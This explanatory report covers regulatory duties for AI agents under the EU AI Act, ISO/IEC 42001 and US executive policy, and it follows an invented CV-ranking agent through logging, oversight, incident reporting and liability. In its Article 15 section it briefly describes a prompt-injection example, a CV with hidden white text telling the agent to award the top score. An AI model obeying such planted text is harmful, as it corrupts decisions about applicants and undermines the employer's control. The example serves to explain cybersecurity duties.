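# Regulatory duties for AI agents under the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC standards and US executive policy

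## AI agents, audit and accountability, and the three kinds of rule

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking several actions through tools such as email, databases or payment systems, with limited human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and screen job applicants. The rules for agents come from three sources: the European Union's 2024 AI Act; standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC); and orders and memoranda from the US executive branch. Lawmakers and standards committees drafted much of this material before agents were common. They were mostly thinking of products with a fixed use, but an agent chooses its next action while it runs.

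### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue or answer it. The model cannot open a mailbox or change a database by itself, so a second program, called the harness, carries out these actions. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes how the two work together. At each step, the harness gives the model the task and the history of earlier tool calls with their results. The model returns either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. If it returns a call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the history and starts the next step.

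*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) divides this loop into eight stages, including planning (splitting the goal into ordered sub-tasks), action selection, observation (reading what came back) and reflection (evaluating the agent's own output before finalising it). Simple agents skip planning and reflection and call one tool after another.

An invented example illustrates all three bodies of rules. A vendor builds a recruiting agent on another firm's general-purpose model. The agent reads CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and sends rejections. A Spanish employer and a US federal agency both use it. A typical vacancy brings 400 applications and the agent makes about 12 tool calls on each, so it takes about 4,800 actions per vacancy.

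Suppose the agent reaches applicant 212. The model requests the CV, then the job requirements. It finds a gap in the employment dates and searches the applicant database for an earlier application, which it would not have done for applicant 211. It writes a score, compares that score with the others and sends a rejection. Nobody at the vendor specified this sequence in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) bases its definition of an agent on the fact that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number at run time. The paper calls the resulting series of steps an execution path. Each step has an action type, an input and an output.

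Whether an agent's action raises a governance problem depends on the steps before it. An email from the agent to a hiring manager is routine, but it becomes a data-protection problem if, three steps earlier, the agent opened a medical certificate the applicant had attached and copied a line from it. A rule based only on the action "send email" misses this problem.

If a recruiter spent thirty seconds approving each of the 4,800 actions, approvals for one vacancy would take 40 hours. Few buyers would pay for an agent that needed so much of their time, so in practice people approve some steps and the agent carries out the rest without approval.

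A traditional chatbot does none of this. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) gives a travel example in which generative AI can draft an itinerary, while an agent also makes the booking and checks it against other appointments. The distinction is less clear in current products. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the traditional, stateless chatbot from its class of agents but includes a chat assistant that has lasting memory and runs tools in a loop. The two can look identical on a screen, so a product's name does not reliably show whether it is an agent.

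*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, based on five features: planning, using external tools, taking intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing the world outside the system, and adjusting the plan in light of results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It describes autonomy as a matter of degree, from systems that need confirmation for every action to systems that need none.

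### Model, system, provider and deployer

Which firm owes which duty depends on the distinction between an agent and the model beneath it. The Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, in definitions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can become part of many systems. The Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats these two definitions as sufficient.

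Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on someone else's model creates two objects of regulation, the model and the agent as a system. The firm that made the model has duties for it, and the agent's provider and deployer each have a different set of duties for the agent. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for purely personal purposes.

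In the recruiting case, the vendor is the provider of the system, the firm behind the model is the provider of the model, and the Spanish employer is the deployer. An employer that built its own agent and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer. The US agency runs the same software, but the Act ordinarily does not apply to the agency when it fills a post in Ohio.

The provider also sets the system's intended purpose, which under the Act includes uses described in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and even sales material, such as a brochure that offers the agent for ranking candidates. That purpose makes the agent a high-risk AI system. This category carries the Act's heaviest system-level duties and covers safety parts of regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as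 an example, and Nannini and colleagues place an agent with almost the same tasks as the invented one under Annex III's recruitment entry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the start date for these high-risk duties.

### Four questions about one rejection

Six months later applicant 212 complains. An investigator would want to know four different things, and each has its own term.

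| Term | Question | For applicant 212 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditability | What happened? | Records show each tool call from the CV to the rejection, with the permission and the rule behind it |
| Accountability | Who answers for it? | An identifiable person or organisation must explain the rejection and bear the consequences |
| Documentation | What did the provider promise beforehand? | The vendor's papers state the agent's purpose, its limits and when a recruiter should step in |
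| Policy enforcement | What did the safeguards prevent? | Software blocks any rejection that no recruiter has confirmed |

A system is auditable if an outsider can use records to reconstruct and check what it did, under what authority and by which rules. Auditing relies on event logs, which are automatic, time-stamped records. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) recommends recording every step in detail, including prompts, tool calls, responses, delays and errors, because ordinary software tests before release are not enough for an agent whose behaviour is partly random and depends on its tools. An engineer could use such a log to debug the agent, but the investigator might still be unable to tell who chose the cut-off score or whether the recruiter who started the run had authority to reject anyone, since the listed items include neither.

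Accountability is harder to assign when three firms are behind one email. The employer can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the model's maker. Any of them can also argue that nobody intended the outcome. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori's point that the Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on compensation for defective products, lets a manufacturer plead that it lost control of the product unintentionally. Gori asks whether that plea should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the harm. Under the second approach, a firm's defence would depend heavily on its documentation and the safeguards it had running.

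Runtime policy enforcement means that software outside the model checks each action an agent proposes against rules before the action takes effect. A developer can also write "never reject anyone without confirmation" into the agent's instructions, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* lists such internal guardrails among an agent's usual parts, but the agent may fail to follow them. A separate program can hold back a rejection email whether or not the model complies, though it can only enforce rules that someone has managed to state precisely. This makes "rank fairly" much harder to program than "confirm before rejecting."

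Human oversight applies to all four. It means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use. A recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in ten minutes satisfies the software check. The log will show 300 confirmations, but that doesn't establish that the recruiter exercised judgement.

### Whom each kind of rule binds, and who checks

If the vendor stops keeping logs, a Spanish authority could order it to correct this once the Act's duties for recruitment systems apply. An auditor could withdraw the vendor's ISO/IEC certificate, if it has one, and the US agency could end the contract, if the contract required logs. Only the Spanish order would rest on a law that binds the vendor directly.

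The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. *Article 2*, as amended and published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is for use there. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Gori, quoted in Soares's article, calls the Act "product legislation", which fits because most of its duties attach to products that someone sells or puts into service.

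Before a high-risk system is sold, the provider or an outside body carries out a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Commission and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Since that month, the AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

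ISO/IEC standards have no legal force of their own. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. It is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns roles, checks itself and improves. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. An organisation that wants proof of compliance hires a certification body to audit it, and accreditation bodies assess the certifiers against a companion standard, as iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* explains. Because the audit examines the organisation, a certificate can show that a vendor has a working procedure for complaints about its agent, but not that the agent ranked applicant 212 correctly.

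A standard becomes binding when a contract or a law calls for it. The Spanish employer, for example, could require certification in its contract with the vendor. EU law also gives legal effect to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply, and public authorities have to prove otherwise, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. The Commission considers that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it has requested a separate standard. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has done useful preparatory work but still has to show compliance with the Act by other means.

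A US executive order is weaker than a statute and more direct than a standard. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. A later president can generally revoke it. Executive orders govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee report quoted in *Executive Orders*. The Office of Management and Budget coordinates the drafting of orders and issues memoranda that turn policy into instructions for agencies. Much of the checking also stays inside the executive branch. Courts cannot review the President's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they can set aside an agency's actions under an order if those actions conflict with a statute.

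These orders affect companies mainly through procurement, funding and voluntary agreements. The federal agency in the recruiting case must follow the President's policy on AI, and it passes the relevant parts on to the vendor as contract terms. The vendor can refuse those terms without breaking the law, but it loses the sale.

Voluntary measures have a longer history with developers of large models. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained commitments from leading developers to test their systems, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted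 that the order does not compel them to share information about their latest models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the order's government review, up to 30 days before release, with a mandatory Biden-era requirement that the Trump administration revoked on 20 January 2025. In under three years, a duty on developers was introduced, revoked and replaced by a voluntary framework, all without a vote in Congress.

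### Main legal steps, 2021 to December 2026

The dates of the Act's passage follow europeansources.info, an index of EU documents.

- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **6 December 2022:** The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopts its position.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI with duties for agencies and some developers.
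- **9 December 2023:** Parliament and Council reach an informal agreement on the Act.
- **December 2023:** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order and signs a replacement.
- **2 February 2025:** The Act's first eight bans take effect.
- **April 2025:** The Office of Management and Budget issues new memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.
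- **July 2025:** The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models appears.
- **2 August 2025:** The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **19 November 2025:** The Commission proposes amendments to the Act, the "Digital Omnibus".
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an order on a national policy framework for AI.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs the order on advanced AI innovation and security.
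- **24 July 2026:** The EU publishes the amendments, which postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission and national authorities begin enforcement, and new transparency rules apply.
- **2 December 2026:** A ninth ban takes effect, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

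## What the EU AI Act of 2024 requires for high-risk systems

### A product law drafted before agents

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 treated AI systems much as EU law already treated lifts, toys and medical devices. A manufacturer designs a product for a stated use, checks it against a list of requirements, documents the check and puts the product on sale. Public authorities step in later if the product proves dangerous. EU lawyers call this model the New Legislative Framework. Nannini and colleagues recommend reading the AI Act alongside the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on the framework, which explains terms such as "placing on the market". The Act departs from the model in one respect, because its requirements cover harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as harm to health and safety.

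The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. During the negotiations, Parliament and Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, but the chapter on high-risk systems kept its product-safety structure. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May, according to europeansources.info. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly adopted.

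The Act does not define agents. Nannini and colleagues say this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition of "AI system" that they would not have to rewrite whenever architectures changed. That fairly explains the definition, but it doesn't show that anyone drafting the high-risk duties considered systems that choose their own next step. Most of those duties assume that a provider can describe in advance what its product will do.

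### Why Annex III covers the recruiting agent

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III's recruitment entry, point 4(a), specifically mentions tasks such as filtering job applications, screening CVs and evaluating candidates. The hypothetical agent does all three.

According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, a ranking tool is high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final decision and can override the scores, because the scores are a primary input to that decision. The same page exempts a tool that only schedules interviews or only acknowledges applications. The vendor could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for its scheduler by selling it as a separate product, but not while one system both schedules and ranks. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that the exemption never covers an Annex III system that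 profiles individuals. Scoring people from their employment history probably counts as profiling.

### What the vendor does before the sale

Article 9 requires a risk management system. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes it as a continuous process throughout the system's life. The vendor identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how serious they are under intended use and foreseeable misuse. It adds any risks that later appear in data from customers. The vendor then removes risks through design where it can, mitigates those it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and training about the rest.

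Before the sale, the vendor must also test the agent against metrics defined in advance, under the testing paragraphs of Article 9 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. For example, a vendor worried that the agent marks down people who took parental leave could build pairs of CVs that differ only in an 18-month gap, and decide in advance that the two scores must fall within two points of each other in 95% of pairs. These figures are invented, and the Act sets none. The vendor chooses the metric and the pass mark, and an authority can later ask whether the choice was reasonable. This kind of test checks final scores. Article 9 doesn't expressly require tests of the sequence of tool calls behind a score, although an agent that reached good scores by opening medical certificates would be unlikely to comply.

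The vendor should address foreseeable misuse in the risk file, such as a recruiter confirming 300 rejections in ten minutes. It might limit how many rejections a person can confirm at once.

Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data that developers use to train, validate and test models. If the vendor adapts the underlying model using an employer's past hiring decisions, it must examine those decisions for bias. If the vendor does no training itself, Article 10 arguably applies only to its test data.

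Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems, as an agent does at nearly every step. The cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's behaviour, including inputs designed to make the model err. One such attack is a CV with white text on a white background that tells the agent to award the top score. The Act leaves the technical defence to the vendor.

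#### The technical file

Under Article 11, the vendor must draw up technical documentation before the agent goes on the market and keep it up to date. It must give authorities enough information to assess whether the agent complies. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Nine headings appear on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, and for the recruiting agent they would produce a file roughly like this:

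- The agent's name, version and intended purpose, and the software it works with: the mailbox, the calendar and the applicant database.
- How the vendor built it, including the other firm's model and how the vendor integrated it, what the score optimises for, and which trade-offs the vendor made.
- Test logs and test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible.
- Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, such as applicants with foreign degrees, and the unintended outcomes that the vendor can foresee.
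- An assessment of the human oversight that the agent needs.
- The reasons why the chosen performance metrics suit a recruiting agent.
- The risk management system, the cybersecurity measures and the plan for monitoring the agent after the sale.
- Changes the vendor has made, and changes it has planned in advance.
- The standards it applied, or its own solutions where it applied none, and a copy of the declaration of conformity.

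These headings cover the design thoroughly, but none expressly requires the vendor's standing instructions to the model or a table of what the agent may do with each tool, such as read, send or delete email. A careful vendor would include both, under design specifications and cybersecurity. An authority could probably insist on them, since the file must demonstrate compliance and is hard to assess without them.

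#### Instructions, quality management and the conformity check

The employer never needs to see most of that file, but it receives instructions for use under Article 13 of EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The instructions identify the provider and explain the agent's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where relevant, they also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They are legally significant for the employer too, because they define which uses count as proper.

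Article 17 requires the vendor to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for how it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products. The system must include procedures for reporting incidents and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The vendor can scale the system to the size of its organisation, but the system must still be as rigorous as compliance requires.

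The conformity assessment in Article 43 checks whether a system meets these requirements. For recruitment systems, the vendor carries it out alone. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and checks that the agent's design process and monitoring match the file. Outside assessors are involved mainly for biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need them. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the remaining formalities: an EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking that also appears on toys and appliances, and registration.

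The vendor writes, checks and signs the main evidence about its own agent. This is normal in EU product law and much cheaper than outside review, but it also means that an authority may see this evidence for the first time only after someone has complained.

### Which of the 4,800 actions belong in the log

Article 12 has two main parts, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. And its logging must capture events relevant to three purposes:

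- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose);
- helping the provider monitor the system after the sale;
- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, including one that ranks applicants, the provider uses the three purposes to decide what to record.

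The split of the recruiting agent's actions below is invented, but it shows how the purposes apply to different steps.

| Action | Calls per applicant | Calls per vacancy | Case for logging under Article 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the CV, attachments and job requirements | 4 | 1,600 | Good: shows which data could have affected the score |
| Searching for earlier applications | 1 | 400 | Strong: the agent chooses to consult further personal data |
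| Writing a score and comparing it with others | 2 | 800 | Strong: discrimination would show up here |
| Requesting confirmation, sending the result, changing the applicant's status | 3 | 1,200 | Strong: these steps affect the applicant directly |
| Checking calendars and formatting messages | 2 | 800 | Weak, unless a call fails |

On this reading, the case for including 2,400 of the actions is strong, and the case for including another 1,600 is good. A vendor could defend leaving out most of the remaining 800.

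Logging all 4,800 actions would be simpler and probably wiser. Selective logging requires a rule, written in advance, about which actions will matter, and nobody at the vendor knew that the agent would look up applicant 212's earlier application. At two kilobytes an entry, the log for a whole vacancy takes up less than ten megabytes, so storage is not a problem. The main drawback is privacy, because a log that copies each CV in full creates a second store of personal data. An entry should therefore normally hold a document's identifier and version, with the content kept elsewhere under tighter access.

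The most practical help so far is a non-binding logging guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). One of its worked examples, a system that evaluates employees for promotion, is close to the recruiting agent. AESIA suggests that the log for that system should hold the time of each action, the user who performed it, the candidate's profile, the scores and comments, any decision that followed and its justification, and any alert about discriminatory patterns. The guide's general list of useful fields adds the model's version and configuration. A vendor that had logged the version could tell whether the model was updated between applicants 211 and 212.

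In the guide's method, the provider starts from the risk file, decides whether each measure in it needs a record as evidence that the measure worked, and then designs the record. If the vendor's safeguard is "no rejection without confirmation", the log needs an entry for each confirmation, showing who confirmed and when. This method gives an auditor something to check the log against, but it covers only events connected with risks that the vendor has already identified.

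#### Reasons and delegations

Article 12 does not require providers to record why an agent acted. The log might show that the agent searched the applicant database at 10:42 and lowered a score at 10:43, but not whether the search led to the lower score. The vendor could store the model's explanation of each step, but that explanation is also model output and may not match what produced the score.

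Delegation is a similar case. Suppose the recruiting agent passes a foreign diploma to a second agent that checks qualifications, and the second agent wrongly reports it as invalid. An investigator would want to know which agent gave the instruction, what permissions it passed on, and which person's authority the agents were acting under. None of these details appears in the Act's provisions on logging. Annex IV requires a description of how a system interacts with other AI systems, and Article 72 requires the provider, where relevant, to analyse such interactions after the sale, but neither requires a record of each handover.

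The three purposes arguably imply more than the bare wording. If a risk arises from a handover, the handover is an event relevant to identifying that risk, so the log should include it. This seems right for the diploma case. But the vendor still decides the format, so two compliant vendors could produce logs that no outsider can compare or combine.

### What the recruiter must be able to do

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that sends rejections needs more than one that drafts them. The vendor can build measures into the product, or specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the agent's design must enable the overseers to do, as appropriate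 and proportionate:

- Understand the agent's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including noticing anomalies. The recruiter should know, for example, that the agent reads scanned CVs badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.
- Interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees a score of 59 against a cut-off of 60 needs to know whether one point means anything.
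- Decide not to use the agent in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or halt the agent with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The last two take more engineering in an agent than in a program that prints a ranking. If a recruiter stops the agent halfway through applicant 150, the database may already list that person as rejected although no email has gone out. To stop in a safe state, the agent would have to either send the email or undo the database entry. Some actions also can't be fully reversed, since the employer can reopen an application but cannot unsend a rejection. This is a strong practical reason to ask for confirmation before the email is sent rather than offer an override afterward, though Article 14 doesn't require this for recruitment. It requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric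 identification.

### After the sale: monitoring and incident reports

The vendor's duties continue while customers use the agent. Article 72 requires a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses performance data, which may come from deployers or other sources, throughout the agent's life, so that the vendor can tell whether the agent still meets the requirements. The vendor of the recruiting agent might compare rejection rates across groups every month, or check whether database searches per applicant rise after a model update.

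Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two of its aims as an early warning system for authorities and clear accountability for providers. The deadlines on the European Commission's *Article 73* page depend on the harm:

| Event | Latest report after awareness |
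| --- | --- |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are the latest allowed. The vendor has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can send an incomplete report first.

A recruiting agent can cause a serious incident without physically harming anyone, because the definition also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Suppose the employer discovers on 3 March that the agent has lowered the score of every applicant who mentioned a disability. This would probably breach EU equality law, so if the vendor learned of the problem the same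 day, it would have until 18 March at the latest to report it. If the vendor learned later, the wording leaves some doubt about whose awareness starts the reporting period, and a cautious vendor would count from the employer's discovery. A single unfair rejection is harder to classify, because it may take a court to establish that any breach occurred.

After reporting, the vendor investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the problem. It must tell the authorities before changing the agent in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. It would therefore need to warn them before rewriting the agent's instructions, a change many software teams would make within the hour and mention afterwards. The vendor would also be wise to save the old instructions, the model version and the logs.

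### What the employer owes

The Spanish employer's duties are lighter, and most are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must use the system in line with its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A well-trained junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to pause the agent does not satisfy the rule, because they lack the necessary authority.

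To the extent that the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. For example, a job description that still asks for a driving licence the job no longer needs would be a problem that the vendor could not be expected to spot.

The employer must also monitor the agent in operation. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

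Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to the system. This covers internal candidates for a vacancy. An outside applicant is not yet a worker, but a separate paragraph requires deployers to tell anyone about whom an Annex III system makes or helps to make a decision. Applicant 212 should therefore learn that an AI system is involved, though the paragraph doesn't require the employer to say which one or how it works. Spanish law may demand more, because the Act allows member states to keep laws that are more favourable to workers, a provision included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

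#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses an agent to recruit office staff does not have to do this assessment, even though its applicants face the same agent and risks as applicants for jobs at a town hall.

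Article 27's assessment duty covers only some private organisations. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links public services to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing, so a private hospital might well have to assess the agent before using it to recruit nurses. The recital doesn't make clear whether the duty covers hiring as well as the treatment of patients, but Article 27 refers to the kind of deployer and makes no exception for internal uses.

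The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what a fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they may suffer. It also describes its oversight measures and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that these contents are a minimum and that national authorities may require more rigorous scrutiny from public-sector deployers. It contrasts this with providers' duties, which are the same across the EU so that products can circulate freely.

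#### Applicant 212 asks why

Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies to every Annex III category except critical infrastructure.

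The employer must give this explanation, although the vendor may be the only firm that knows how the agent works. An adequate reply to applicant 212 might state that the agent scored the application at 54, that the cut-off was 60, that a missing certificate accounted for most of the difference, and that a named team reviewed the result. A reply that "an automated tool assisted our recruiters" would not explain the main elements of the decision. To give the adequate reply, the employer needs records of how the agent reached the score. Article 86 therefore puts some indirect pressure on firms to record the reasons for a decision, which Article 12 does not require.

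The right does not include access to the log or the technical file, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, has published an argument that its practical effect may be small because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right. For a rejected applicant, the GDPR right may well be the better route if the agent made the decision without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 is more useful where a recruiter took part, because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output.

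### How an employer can become the provider

A deployer can take on all of the provider's duties without writing any software. Article 25 sets out three ways this can happen, and recruiting offers a simple example of each.

The employer might put its own name on the vendor's agent and offer it to its subsidiaries. It might substantially modify the agent in a way that leaves it high-risk, perhaps by retraining it to make final hiring decisions that the vendor never assessed. Or it might tell a general office assistant that was not sold for recruitment to rank CVs. The third case is the most likely with agents, since a manager can change what a general-purpose agent is for by typing a paragraph. The employer would then need a risk management system, a technical file and a conformity assessment, even though it only rents the tool.

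The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that particular system, but it still has duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in July 2026, it must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives general-purpose vendors a clear reason to include that restriction in their terms. Nannini and colleagues say these vendors must choose between excluding uses such as employment, by contract and by technical means, and designing for the most demanding rules that a foreseeable use would trigger.

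Article 25 also requires the recruiting vendor to have a written agreement with the developer of its model, specifying the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The same duty covers suppliers of tools, services and components, which may well include the agent's email and calendar services. It exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose model. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act, and an agent with a dozen connected services is a good example. A small vendor may also be unable to negotiate a large model developer's standard terms.

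### Who holds which file, and whose name is in it

Put together, these articles split the evidence about one rejection between two firms.

| Holder | File | Minimum time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Technical file, quality management documents and declaration of conformity | 10 years after the agent goes on the market |
| Vendor | Event logs under its control | 6 months |
| Vendor | Written agreements with the model developer and other suppliers | None stated |
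| Employer | Event logs under its control | 6 months |
| Employer | Instructions for use, assignment of overseers, notices to workers and applicants | None stated |
| Employer, if it is a public body or provides public services | Fundamental rights impact assessment | None stated |

Article 18 sets the ten-year period, and Articles 19 and 26 set the six-month period for providers and deployers respectively. Both firms must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, subject to other law, particularly data protection law. Applicant 212 complained six months after the rejection, so a firm that deleted its logs on the first permitted day might have none left to show. For recruitment, the period should at least cover the time an applicant has to bring a discrimination claim. AESIA adds that nobody should destroy records involved in legal proceedings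 without authorisation, and that firms should document every deletion.

The vendor and the employer should settle in the contract who controls the logs. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers and the employer sees only a dashboard, the vendor probably controls the detailed log and the employer controls whatever it can export. If the contract doesn't mention logs, each firm could assume that the other keeps them.

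The Act requires several people to be named. The people responsible sign the test reports, and someone signs the declaration of conformity for the vendor. The vendor's accountability framework assigns responsibilities to management and staff, and the employer assigns particular people to oversee the agent. AESIA goes further in its promotion example and divides log management into nine roles, from deciding what to record to authorising deletion. One person may hold several roles. AESIA suggests having someone independent of the system's development capture the records, which makes it harder for a developer to leave out unfavourable entries.

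None of the binding rules explicitly requires an employer to record who confirmed a particular rejection. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A prudent employer would record which recruiter confirmed the rejection of applicant 212, and could hardly supervise its overseers otherwise, but it has to infer that duty from the general purposes of logging.

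### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching most provider and deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies. A recruiting vendor with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €600,000 for a missing log, while one with a turnover of €1 billion could face €30 million.

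In the 2024 text, the €15 million ceiling on fines applies to breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26, but not to failures to carry out the impact assessment under Article 27 or give the explanation under Article 86. Member states must set the penalties for other infringements, and they decide whether and how much their public authorities can be fined. Public authorities, which must carry out most of the impact assessments, may therefore face the least financial pressure to do so.

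### An agent that pays invoices

Another company uses an agent built on the same model, with the same kind of harness, to read invoices, compare them with purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payments. Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list. Nannini and colleagues include an agent like this in their survey of common uses and find that it becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness.

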